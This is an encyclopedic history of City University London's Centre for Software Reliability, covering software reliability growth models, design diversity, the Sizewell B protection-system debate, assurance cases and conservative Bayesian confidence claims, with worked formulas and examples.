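# The Centre for Software Reliability at City University London: founding and history

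## The founding of the centre and the problem it took on, to 1986

The Centre for Software Reliability (CSR) is a research centre at City St George's, University of London, which was called City University when the centre opened in 1983. Its staff study how to assess and contain risk in systems that depend on software. City St George's lists nuclear reactor protection systems, medical infusion pumps and an air traffic control system among their recent subjects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, has provided about half of their research money. The centre now studies dependability, which covers a system's reliability, safety, security and availability. The field was narrower in the early 1980s, when Bev Littlewood, the statistician who founded the centre, wanted to know how to measure a program's reliability and how to tell whether the measurement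 was any good.

### Why hardware methods did not carry over

Engineers already had well-tried methods for assessing the reliability of hardware. Cusick (2019) recounts in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* that unreliable vacuum tubes drove the growth of reliability engineering in the 1950s. Tubes wear out or break, and an engineer can run a thousand of them on a bench, count how many fail each month and use the count to predict the life of the next batch. A program does not wear out, and every copy of it is identical, so any fault in it has been there since its programmers finished work.

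A *fault* is a defect in a program, such as a "less than" sign where the programmer needed "less than or equal to". A *failure* occurs when the program does the wrong thing in use. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure, because only particular inputs expose it.

Some engineers have concluded from this that a probability of failure means nothing. They argue that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time the same circumstances recur, so the program is either correct or incorrect and no chance is involved. The usual reply, which Littlewood shares, is that chance enters through the program's use, because nobody knows which inputs will expose the remaining faults or when users will supply them. Failures therefore arrive at unpredictable times, and a statistician can treat them as a random process.

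On that view, *software reliability* is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions of use. The conditions matter because a program may be reliable in one office and fail often in another where people use different features. Some systems, such as the shutdown system of a reactor, act only when called on. For these, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that the system fails to act when called on. A pfd of 0.001 means one failure in a thousand demands, on average.

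Repairing software also differs from repairing a machine. Replacing a worn valve returns a machine to its former state, whereas removing a fault creates a new program, which is probably, though not certainly, better than the old one. Failures recorded before the repair therefore came from a different program than the one now in use. A *reliability growth model* is a statistical model that takes this into account. It predicts future failures from the record of past failures while programmers are finding and removing faults.

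Demand for such predictions predated the centre. At a NATO conference on software engineering in 1968, Llewelyn and Wickens complained that customers had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They wanted experiments that could give buyers whatever degree of confidence they required. According to Cusick, Hudson had produced the first software reliability model in 1967, and several others followed in the early 1970s.

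### Littlewood's quarrel with the first models

Littlewood took a mathematics degree at Imperial College London in 1963 and a master's degree in statistics in 1966. City St George's dates the start of his employment at City to the same year. He received his doctorate, in statistics and computer science, in January 1978, after publishing on software reliability for almost five years. He spent 1980–81 as a visiting associate professor at George Washington University and became professor of software engineering at City in 1985.

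The model that he spent much of this time arguing against was the work of Jelinski and Moranda, who published it in 1971–72. They assumed that a program begins with $N$ faults, that every fault has the same failure rate $\phi$, and that programmers remove each fault, perfectly and at once, when it first causes a failure. After $i-1$ repairs there are $N-i+1$ faults left, so the failure rate of the program is

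$$\lambda_i = \phi\,(N-i+1)$$

and the time to the next failure follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda_i$. Suppose there are ten faults, each with a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours. The new program fails about every 100 hours. After five repairs the mean rises to 200 hours, after nine to 1,000, and after the tenth repair the program never fails again.

The analyst has to estimate $N$ and $\phi$ from the observed times between failures. Littlewood and his colleague J. L. Verrall showed in 1981 that the usual estimate of $N$, the number of faults, is infinite unless those times tend to lengthen. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, a doctoral thesis that Littlewood supervised, records two more basic complaints about the model, that it assumes the failure rate falls in fixed, equal steps and that it treats every fault as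 contributing equally.

Littlewood and Verrall had offered an alternative as early as 1973, at a symposium in New York. They kept the exponential distribution for each time between failures, $t_i$, but gave up counting faults. Instead they treated the rate $\lambda_i$ as itself uncertain, with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities:

$$f(t_i \mid \lambda_i) = \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}, \qquad f(\lambda_i) = \frac{\psi(i)^{\alpha}\,\lambda_i^{\alpha-1}\,e^{-\psi(i)\lambda_i}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}$$

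Averaging over the possible values of $\lambda_i$ gives the distribution of the time to the next failure:

$$f(t_i) = \frac{\alpha\,\psi(i)^{\alpha}}{\left(\psi(i)+t_i\right)^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and the analyst chooses the function $\psi(i)$, for example a straight line $\beta_1 + \beta_2 i$ with constants estimated from the data. The average value of $\lambda_i$ is $\alpha/\psi(i)$. If $\psi(i)$ increases from one repair to the next, the failure rate tends to fall.

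In this model, a repair tends to lower the failure rate but can raise it, as when a bug fix introduces a new bug. Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions rule out such an increase, so allowing it is the main gain in realism. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\psi(i) = 100i$ hours, the mean time to failure is 100 hours at the start and 200 hours after the first repair, yet there is about a 26% chance that the first repair raises the program's failure rate.

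The two models also treat failure-free running differently. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the failure rate stays constant until the next repair. In Littlewood and Verrall's, the rate after $t$ hours without failure is $\alpha/(\psi(i)+t)$, which falls as $t$ grows. The program has not changed, but the analyst has more evidence that its true rate is low. The model's weak point is $\psi(i)$, because no theory of debugging determines its shape. The model also gives no estimate of how many faults remain.

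Littlewood did not think that estimate worth much. He put the issue in the title of a 1980 conference paper, *What makes a reliable program – few bugs, or a small failure rate*. For example, a program might have 101 faults, one that causes a failure every 100 hours on average and a hundred that each cause one every million hours. Together the hundred rare faults cause about one failure every 10,000 hours. Users would therefore be better served by removing only the frequent fault, which leaves a hundred bugs and a failure about every 10,000 hours, than by removing all the rare ones, which leaves a single bug and a failure about every 100 hours.

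Faults that often cause failures also tend to be found first, so early repairs ought to improve reliability more than late ones. Littlewood built this into another model, published in 1981, in which the program has $N$ faults whose individual rates come from a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A fault that has stayed hidden through a total running time $\tau$ has an expected rate of $\alpha/(\beta+\tau)$, so the longer a fault has stayed hidden, the less its removal is expected to improve reliability. Statisticians still work with both this model and Jelinski and Moranda's. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (2026) uses them as test cases and shows that Littlewood's model reduces to Jelinski and Moranda's in the limit where the rate per fault stops declining with time.

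### One name, two universities

The fullest first-hand account of the founding is Tom Anderson and Joan Atkinson's memoir *View From The Desk* (2022), published in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Anderson founded the sister centre at Newcastle University, and Atkinson helped to run the clubs attached to it. They call the piece gossip and admit to having forgotten a lot, but the outline is clear. In the early 1980s, worry in industry and universities about unreliable software led specialists to form a national group called the Centre for Software Reliability. To give the group a formal footing, Littlewood at City and Anderson at Newcastle each set up a university research centre under its name. City concentrated on assessing software reliability and Newcastle on achieving it. The split suited the founders, since Anderson's own research was on software fault tolerance, the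 design of programs that keep working despite their faults.

This history probably explains why sources give different founding dates. The Centre for Software Reliability's *What is the National CSR?* dates the national body to 1982. For the centre at City, both City St George's and the IEEE Computer Society's *Bev Littlewood*, a profile of him as an award recipient, give 1983. Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* of Anderson gives 1984 for Newcastle. Older versions of the Wikipedia article on CSR also say 1984, perhaps because someone took Newcastle's date for the whole organisation. Littlewood is the documented founder of the City centre. Lorenzo Strigini and Robin Bloomfield came afterwards, and each later directed it.

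The two centres shared a series of workshops, and the proceedings reflect how they divided the work. According to the Centre for Software Reliability's *Items Published for CSR*, the first workshop, at the University of East Anglia in April 1984, covered requirements, specification and testing, and Anderson edited the book. Littlewood edited the proceedings of the second, on "achievement and assessment", held at Keele in April 1985. Anderson edited those of the third, on safety and security, held in Glasgow in September 1986.

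They also ran clubs for people in industry. The Software Reliability and Metrics Club first met in London in October 1984, with over 100 delegates, and ran for 68 events, until November 2005. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) followed in the same spirit in July 1991, opening to an audience of 256, which Anderson and Atkinson say it has never matched. The SCSC names the Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council as its sponsors. Newcastle managed the club until 2016.

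Much of the early research money came from the Alvey Programme, the British government's scheme for advanced computing research in the 1980s. Newcastle University lists £100,000 from the programme for 1984–88, for helping its software engineering director to plan and monitor research. City spent its share on statistics. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Software Reliability Modelling* describes an Alvey project that City started alone in 1985 and continued from 1986 to 1990 with partners including British Aerospace, GEC, ICL, Logica and Newcastle. The centre received £750,000 for the second phase.

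### Which prediction to believe

By the mid-1980s a project manager with a list of failure times could choose among about a dozen growth models and get very different answers from them. Critics had mostly compared the models by how plausible their assumptions looked, which Littlewood's group thought inadequate. Littlewood and other colleagues had already found in earlier comparisons that some predictions were extremely poor, notably those from the Jelinski-Moranda model with its usual estimation method.

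Abdel-Ghaly argues that a good model is not enough to produce good predictions. Prediction also requires a way to estimate the model's unknown constants and a way to turn those estimates into a statement about the future, and "disaster can strike" at any of these stages. Standard statistical checks do little to help judge the stages separately, so it is sensible to judge the predictions themselves.

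Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, published a set of techniques for doing so. The basic procedure replays history. The analyst takes the first $i-1$ times between failures, fits a model to them, and obtains a predicted distribution $\hat F_i$ for the next one. The analyst then looks up when the next failure actually came, $t_i$, and calculates

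$$u_i = \hat F_i(t_i),$$

the probability that the prediction had assigned to a failure by that time. The analyst adds the new failure to the record and repeats the exercise. Good predictions produce values of $u_i$ that spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, failures keep arriving sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic. The *u-plot* draws the cumulative distribution of these values against the diagonal line that perfect predictions would follow, and the largest gap between the two measures the bias.

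A model might be too optimistic early in a project and too pessimistic later, in which case the errors could cancel out in the u-plot. The *y-plot* guards against this by keeping the values in time order. A further measure, the *prequential likelihood*, multiplies together the probability densities that a model had assigned to the failure times that in fact occurred:

$$PL = \prod_i \hat f_i(t_i)$$

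If the ratio of one model's score to another's keeps growing as failures accumulate, the first model is predicting better. This measure also penalises predictions that are right on average but fluctuate widely from one failure to the next.

For the thesis, Abdel-Ghaly ran ten models on eighteen sets of times between failures, and eight models on eleven further sets that recorded only the number of failures in each period. Many of the records came from the collection of the American engineer John Musa, and one came from British Aerospace. Some of the count data were regrouped versions of Musa's failure times, so the 29 sets are not all independent. Accuracy varied from one set to the next, and Abdel-Ghaly concluded that no model could be trusted on all data. In the 1986 paper, Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues therefore did not try to name a best model. They left users to run several models on their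 own failure data and pick whichever had been predicting well there. In *Forecasting Software Reliability*, Littlewood (1989) showed that users can sometimes also recalibrate a model by using its past errors to correct its next prediction.

Later work supports the finding. *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025) reports a comparison of six models on 60 real sets of defect data. No model fitted best on more than 19 sets, and the model that best fitted the first half of a record did not always best predict the second half, which is a good reason to test predictions instead of fit. The Littlewood-Verrall model also gave very accurate predictions for the projects analysed in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016), chiefly a telecommunications system and a web application.

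In its summary of the Alvey project, the centre said that it was now generally possible to obtain reliability predictions "and know that they are accurate". This seems slightly too strong, because a model that has predicted a program's reliability well can still go wrong when the program or its use changes. The techniques also need a fair number of failures, which a telephone exchange under test will supply, but a reactor shutdown system that is fit for service should have hardly any.

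## From software reliability to dependability, 1987 to 2003

Engineers need a reason to trust a shutdown system without waiting for it to fail. In the 1980s many of them looked to *design diversity*, which means building two or more versions of a system differently so that they are less likely to fail together. Hardware engineers had long fitted spare components in case one broke, but a spare copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so separate teams have to write separate versions. In the simplest arrangement, which suits a reactor, either version can shut the plant down on its own, so the system fails only when both versions fail on the same demand.

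Manufacturers disagreed about whether diverse software was worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that Airbus used it in the A320 family, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777. Its engineers thought that keeping the development teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

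### Why separate versions fail together

Diverse software versions were attractive partly because, if two versions each have a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 and fail independently, both will fail on only one demand in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, though some groups were worse than some single versions.

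Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a reason to expect this. Working at NASA, they imagined everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the proportion whose program would fail on input $x$. Littlewood and his colleagues call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$, so for that one input the versions are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the chance of a joint failure is therefore an average over all the inputs that arise in use:

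$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult.

Suppose that half of all inputs have $\theta = 0$ and the other half have $\theta = 0.02$. The versions can fail only on the second half, where both fail with probability $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, so the probability of a joint failure across all inputs is 0.0002. If failures were independent, it would be $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, since the average of $\theta$ is 0.01. Once the first version has failed, the input must be from the second half, so the second version fails with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01.

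The error from assuming independence can be much larger when the hard inputs are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of demands cause no failures in any program, but up to 70% of programs fail on some of the rest. A single version has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0058. A pair has 0.0037, which is 110 times what it would be if the versions failed independently, so adding the second version removes only about a third of the failures.

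Littlewood took up the problem with D. R. Miller, with whom he had compared reliability predictions in the early 1980s, and they presented early results at the centre's 1987 conference in Bristol. In the full account, Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two teams to use different development methods. One team might have to use a different programming language, for example, or a different way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

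$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance can be negative. If the opposite half of the inputs were hard for the second method in the example above, each version would still have a pfd of 0.01, but no input could make both fail, so the probability of joint failure would be 0. The covariance would be −0.0001, which exactly cancels the first term.

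In theory, two versions can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from the Knight and Leveson data, it was positive. They found a negative one only in an experiment in which the researchers had planted the errors. The theory still supports the more modest advice to use two different methods if they produce equally reliable programs on average, since a pair that uses both should be more reliable than a pair that uses one of them twice. Pairing a good method with a much poorer one may still be less reliable than using the good one twice, and the advice can be wrong for systems that decide by majority vote.

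Both models also average over hypothetical programs. They show why an assessor should not multiply two programs' pfds together, but they cannot give the pfd of the installed pair, which the assessor has to find by testing the two programs together.

### How much testing can show

If a system has a pfd of $p$, the chance that it survives $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants 99% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 needs a test so long that a system exactly at that limit would have only a 1% chance of passing:

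$$(1-10^{-4})^n = 0.01, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-10^{-4})} \approx 46{,}000$$

That is 46,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is laborious but possible. A system that runs continuously with a failure rate $\lambda$ has a probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ of surviving $t$ hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take 525 years.

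Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the usual limit for civil aircraft. This is less extreme than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. A safety-critical processor for urban trains had a limit a thousand times stricter.

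Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the assessor believed before the test. For an assessor who begins in ignorance and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

This gives even odds that the system will run for as long again as it already has. A firmer initial belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, the assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The test is enough if the assessor initially put the chance at about 46%, in which case a thousand hours without failure add about four percentage points.

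So the assessor needs a good reason for a strong initial belief, and Littlewood and Strigini examined possible reasons, including the developer's record. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all $n$ of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it will do so again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes in five projects, there is still a one in seven chance that the next project falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few developers could show that their earlier systems had reached such levels, and nobody had a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

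Mathematical proof has different weaknesses. A proof can contain a mistake, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Structural engineers allow for this kind of uncertainty by designing for a heavier load than they expect. Software has no dependable equivalent of load, because a program that handles an extreme input can fail on an ordinary one. Design diversity does not remove the uncertainty either, because the assessor would have to know how often the versions fail together, and learning that from tests takes as long as testing any other system.

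Combining the developer's record with the test results helps less than one might hope. The assessor forms an initial belief from the record and uses it to interpret the test. If the record supports only modest confidence and the test is short, the combined result is better than either alone, but still far from one in a billion.

The argument about testing is hard to dispute if the tests resemble real use. The argument about other evidence depends more on judgement, because Littlewood and Strigini could not calculate how much confidence a proof or a good record deserves. They also did not show that software never reaches these levels. Littlewood and colleagues later cited a tentative estimate, based on American aviation records, that some flight software failed between once in a million hours and once in a hundred million. They argued that nobody could have known this before the aircraft entered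 service.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a similar conclusion in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the objections came from two groups. Some practitioners rejected probabilities for design faults and thought that demanding them from suppliers wasted money and encouraged self-deception. Others accepted the argument and used it to defend the existing rules for aircraft software, which asked for good practice but no failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it makes accidents less likely, which is already a claim about probability. This seems right, though it does not establish what probability of failure a regulator should accept.

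They also conceded that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. In such tests, an assessor has to worry more about whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They denied having set any fixed limit, such as a pfd of 1 in 10,000, on what an assessor could claim. The dispute continued into 2022, when, according to City St George's, they published a critical response to a paper by Daniels and Tudor.

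In 1993 they advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need ultra-high dependability from software. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers already had to assume a probability of failure on demand no better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system.

### The argument over Sizewell B

The test case was Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk and, according to The Independent, the first in Britain with a computerised primary safety system. The government told Parliament in June 1989 that a computer-based primary protection system would guard against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would guard against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The software would therefore have no such backup for the rarest faults.

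The primary system had to achieve a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the best figure the guidelines allowed. The Independent reported that members of the government's nuclear safety advisory committee feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults, and that the secondary system would not provide enough back-up if it did. The committee raised the matter formally with the Health and Safety Executive.

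Littlewood served on the committee from 1990 to 2005. City St George's says that he took part in the committee's "extensive discussions, and controversy" over the reactor. He was also a member of the official working group that wrote *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and was responsible for its section on critical computer systems. In October 1990 he presented an edition of BBC2's *Antenna* that he had co-written on safety-critical software, and in 1992 he and Strigini wrote about the risks of software for *Scientific American*.

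By then the public had joined the debate. In January 1993 the minister responsible told the Commons that he had received six letters from MPs on behalf of constituents, and that his officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards (Hansard, 1993). The British Computer Society sent an open letter to the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, suggesting how it might reassure the society about the system. That March the minister reported the inspectorate's view that the letter raised no new safety issues (Hansard, 1993). In December, Virus Bulletin (1993), a computer security magazine, said the primary protection system had caused more controversy than any other part of the plant.

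The inspectorate could refuse to let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel. The government promised that no fuel would be loaded until the inspectorate had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). A ministerial answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* lists the inspectorate's published requirements for the software: evidence of high-quality production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from the prototype to the finished product.

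Littlewood and colleagues report that the testers eventually completed a run long enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. But the inspectorate accepted a weaker figure of 1 in 1,000, for which about 4,600 failure-free demands would have been enough. It could do so because a risk study of the whole plant had found that the risk would remain tolerable.

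Littlewood and Strigini gave a far stricter target for the protection system as a whole, one failure in ten million demands. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 46 million failure-free demands. Multiplying the pfd of the primary system by that of the secondary is valid only if the two fail independently, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warned in 1999 against assuming this even for systems that use different sensors and physical principles. Different sensors are less likely to break together, but the designers of both systems may still find the same situations difficult. An assessor therefore needs positive evidence that the two systems seldom fail together, and has to look beyond the program to the rest of the plant to find it.

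Littlewood later chaired the committee's study group on the safety of operational computer systems, whose members included Robin Bloomfield. The version of the group's final report that names the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, as the committee was then called, is dated October 1997. The Health and Safety Commission published the report in 1998 as *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, by Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield. By then the committee had become the Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee (NuSAC), and its chairman, Sir David Harrison, endorsed the recommendations on its behalf.

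The group wrote in the summary of NuSAC's *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* that computers could make nuclear plants both safer and cheaper, and that there was evidence "after the fact" of their success in safety-critical work. That qualification matters because a regulator has to decide before such evidence is available.

### New colleagues and a wider subject

The 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability came out of a European collaboration, Predictably Dependable Computing Systems (PDCS), which the Commission of the European Communities funded through its ESPRIT research programme. Project members had debated the topic at a workshop in Orsay, near Paris, in October 1990. The project's book, which Littlewood edited with Randell, Laprie and Kopetz, reprinted the paper in 1995.

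Strigini was still working in Pisa when he and Littlewood wrote that paper. City St George's lists him as a researcher at Italy's National Research Council from 1984 to 1995, with a spell at the University of California, Los Angeles, in between. Two of his publications from 1985 are about a system that he and colleagues there had built to experiment with multiple versions of a program. He moved to the centre as a reader in 1995 and became a professor in 1999. Much of his work there in the following years was on diversity, often with Peter Popov. They studied how to choose development methods that would make versions fail differently, and how to put bounds on the reliability of a particular pair of versions.

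They also found a better argument for diversity than average reliability. A project manager builds only one system, and it may turn out unusually bad. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), but reduces the pfd that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. This would happen if the better programs shared their few faults while the worse ones had different extra faults. The second version would then mainly protect against a bad first one.

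Bloomfield and Peter Bishop brought experience from industry to a shared professorship in system and software dependability. Both had worked for the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales. Bloomfield had dealt with the design and validation of control and safety systems for nuclear stations before helping to found Adelard, a safety consultancy, in 1987. Bishop had run experiments on diverse software and, according to City St George's, had been heavily involved in assessing the Sizewell B protection software. City St George's dates Bloomfield's appointment to 2000, while Bishop's own profile gives 2001 as the year he joined. Bloomfield still spent most of his time at Adelard, so the post gave the centre a continuing link with people who had to justify real systems to regulators.

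The wider title of their chair matched a change in the research. Littlewood and Strigini surveyed the field in 2000 in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. The first priority they listed was a shift from software reliability to the dependability of complete systems, measured in ways that matter to users. A complete system includes the people who operate it. The centre pursued this through DIRC, a British interdisciplinary collaboration on dependability that ran from 2000 to 2006, with Bloomfield as its industrial liaison director. One of its studies, on computer aids for reading mammograms, falls mostly after the period covered here.

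Littlewood semi-retired in 2003, after twenty years as director, and Bloomfield took over as head of the centre. By then Littlewood had raised many millions of pounds from British and European funders and from industry. He remained a professor at City and continued to publish with his successors.

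## Assurance cases, confidence and human users, 2003 to 2018

Bloomfield headed the centre from 2003 to 2011, and Strigini was its director from 2012 to 2024. Bloomfield had studied natural sciences at Cambridge and joined the Central Electricity Generating Board in 1976. He and Peter Froome wrote a 1986 paper on using formal methods (mathematical descriptions and proofs of programs) to assess critical software.

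Adelard, the consultancy that he co-founded the following year, helped clients justify their systems to regulators and sold ASCE, a software tool for setting out the justification. It was closely linked to the centre. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, a 2004 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, gave one address in Northampton Square for both Adelard and the university, and listed Bishop and Bloomfield under both. Ideas could therefore pass quickly between research and real safety cases, but it is now hard to tell which organisation should be credited with some of them.

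### How an assurance case works

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a given use in a given setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Claims, arguments, evidence* (CAE) is a notation for such cases that shows the evidence for each claim and the argument that connects them.

Take an invented case for the software that shuts down a reactor. The engineers begin with the claim they need to defend, which is that the shutdown system is safe enough for this reactor. That is too broad to test, so they break it into narrower claims and find an argument and some evidence for each:

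| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 | A worse program would have less than a 1% chance of passing the test | 4,603 simulated demands without a failure |
| The shutdown order always comes in time | The slowest route through the program is still fast enough | Timing analysis of the code |
| Maintenance will not introduce new faults | Trained staff who follow a sound procedure make few mistakes | Training records and audits |

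Next, they write down the assumptions behind each argument. The test is weak evidence if the simulated demands differ from real ones, or if the program that checks the answers can overlook a failure. Finally, someone else looks for gaps. Here, no claim covers a broken temperature sensor, so the reactor could fail to shut down even if all three claims were true. A reviewer could easily miss that gap in a thick folder of test reports.

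In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) set out this structure and distinguished the probabilistic, deterministic and qualitative arguments in the table. They also wanted engineers to start the safety case together with the design. At Darlington, a Canadian nuclear plant, assessing the protection software had taken around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it, and the delay to the reactor's start-up had cost many millions of dollars. Bishop and Bloomfield advised designers to include the cost of the safety case when choosing between designs, which favours simple systems and components with a known record. They also advised operators to keep checking the assumptions and updating the case after the system enters service.

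### Who adopted the method

According to Bloomfield and Bishop's *Safety and Assurance Cases*, the British Ministry of Defence's 1997 standard for safety-critical software was the first to explicitly require a software safety case. Bishop and Bloomfield reported in 1998 that the standard incorporated some of their concepts.

The fullest account of later adoption is *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, a case study of the centre's influence outside academia. City, University of London submitted it to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The university claims that the method originated in the centre's research and that industry and regulators worldwide have increasingly adopted it.

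It is doubtful that the basic method originated at the centre. Bishop and Bloomfield signed the 1998 paper as employees of Adelard, before either had joined City, and credited a European project and a British nuclear research programme for the ideas. The centre has a stronger claim to later additions, including the use of probability models inside assurance cases and CAE Blocks, a set of standard argument fragments with defined meanings that Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova published in 2014.

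The best evidence of adoption is in published guidance. City, University of London reports that CAE Blocks are a core part of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guidance on assessing nuclear software, and that a 2018 British code of practice for connected vehicles also draws on the work. The university also says that over 300 organisations use ASCE and that at least half of them use CAE, but this figure comes from Adelard, which sells the tool. Radiy, a Ukrainian supplier of nuclear control systems, wrote in a letter of support that the centre's modelling had influenced its decision to build diversity into its products. This is more direct evidence of influence, although the university chose which letters to submit.

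### Putting a number on doubt

An assurance case rarely removes all doubt, and the centre's statisticians wanted to know how the remaining doubt affects the figure an engineer can claim. During the assessment of Sizewell B, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as certain. British law already expected operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and the study group that Littlewood chaired afterwards suggested that operators should also be as confident as reasonably practicable in their estimates. Regulators had not taken up the suggestion by 2011, though the nuclear industry's revised principles of 2006 required independent checks to build confidence.

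*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 safety experts from several European countries judged the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a safety function in a nuclear case study. They judged it first after a short presentation, again after asking for more information, and finally after discussing it with each other. Three had serious doubts and gave very high figures. The other nine, taken together, were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 1 in 100, yet the average pfd implied by their beliefs was 1 in 100. A small chance that the system is very bad pulls up the average, which determines the chance of failure on the next demand.

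Few experts can describe their beliefs about every possible pfd, but they may be willing to commit themselves to one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 10,000". Call the stated pfd $y$ and the remaining doubt $x$. The most pessimistic reading is that, if the expert is right, the pfd is exactly $y$, and if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

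$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy$$

With $y = 0.0001$ and $x = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.01, so 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000 supports a claim of only about 1 in 100. To support 1 in 1,000, the doubt has to satisfy

$$x = \frac{0.001 - 0.0001}{1 - 0.0001} \approx 0.0009$$

The expert must therefore be 99.91% confident that the system is ten times better than required. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

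The formula shows that the Sizewell assessors were right to be cautious but wrong in their arithmetic, since a margin of ten is enough only when the doubt is tiny. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derived the same bound and judged it too conservative to be useful by itself, so they added test results. A system that always fails cannot pass even one test, so a single success rules out that possibility. The assessor can then look for the most pessimistic belief still consistent with the evidence.

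Even a few demands without failure can lower the bound considerably. If an expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 0.0005, the most pessimistic chance of failure before any testing is about 0.0105. It drops to 0.0030 after one demand without failure and to 0.00057 after 50. It never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely smaller values are. The expert can lower the bound further by stating a probability that the system has no faults. If that probability is 90%, included in the 99%, 500 demands without failure bring the bound down to about 0.00004.

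This approach became known as *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, then takes the most pessimistic result consistent with those beliefs. Bishop and colleagues warned that the belief that is most pessimistic about the next demand may not be the most pessimistic about surviving the next thousand, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each new question.

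### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers can also reduce doubt by supporting a claim with two different arguments, or legs. For Sizewell B, one leg concerned the quality of the development process and the other the finished software. As with two versions of a program, engineers hope that the legs will not share the same weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to study this approach mathematically in 2003.

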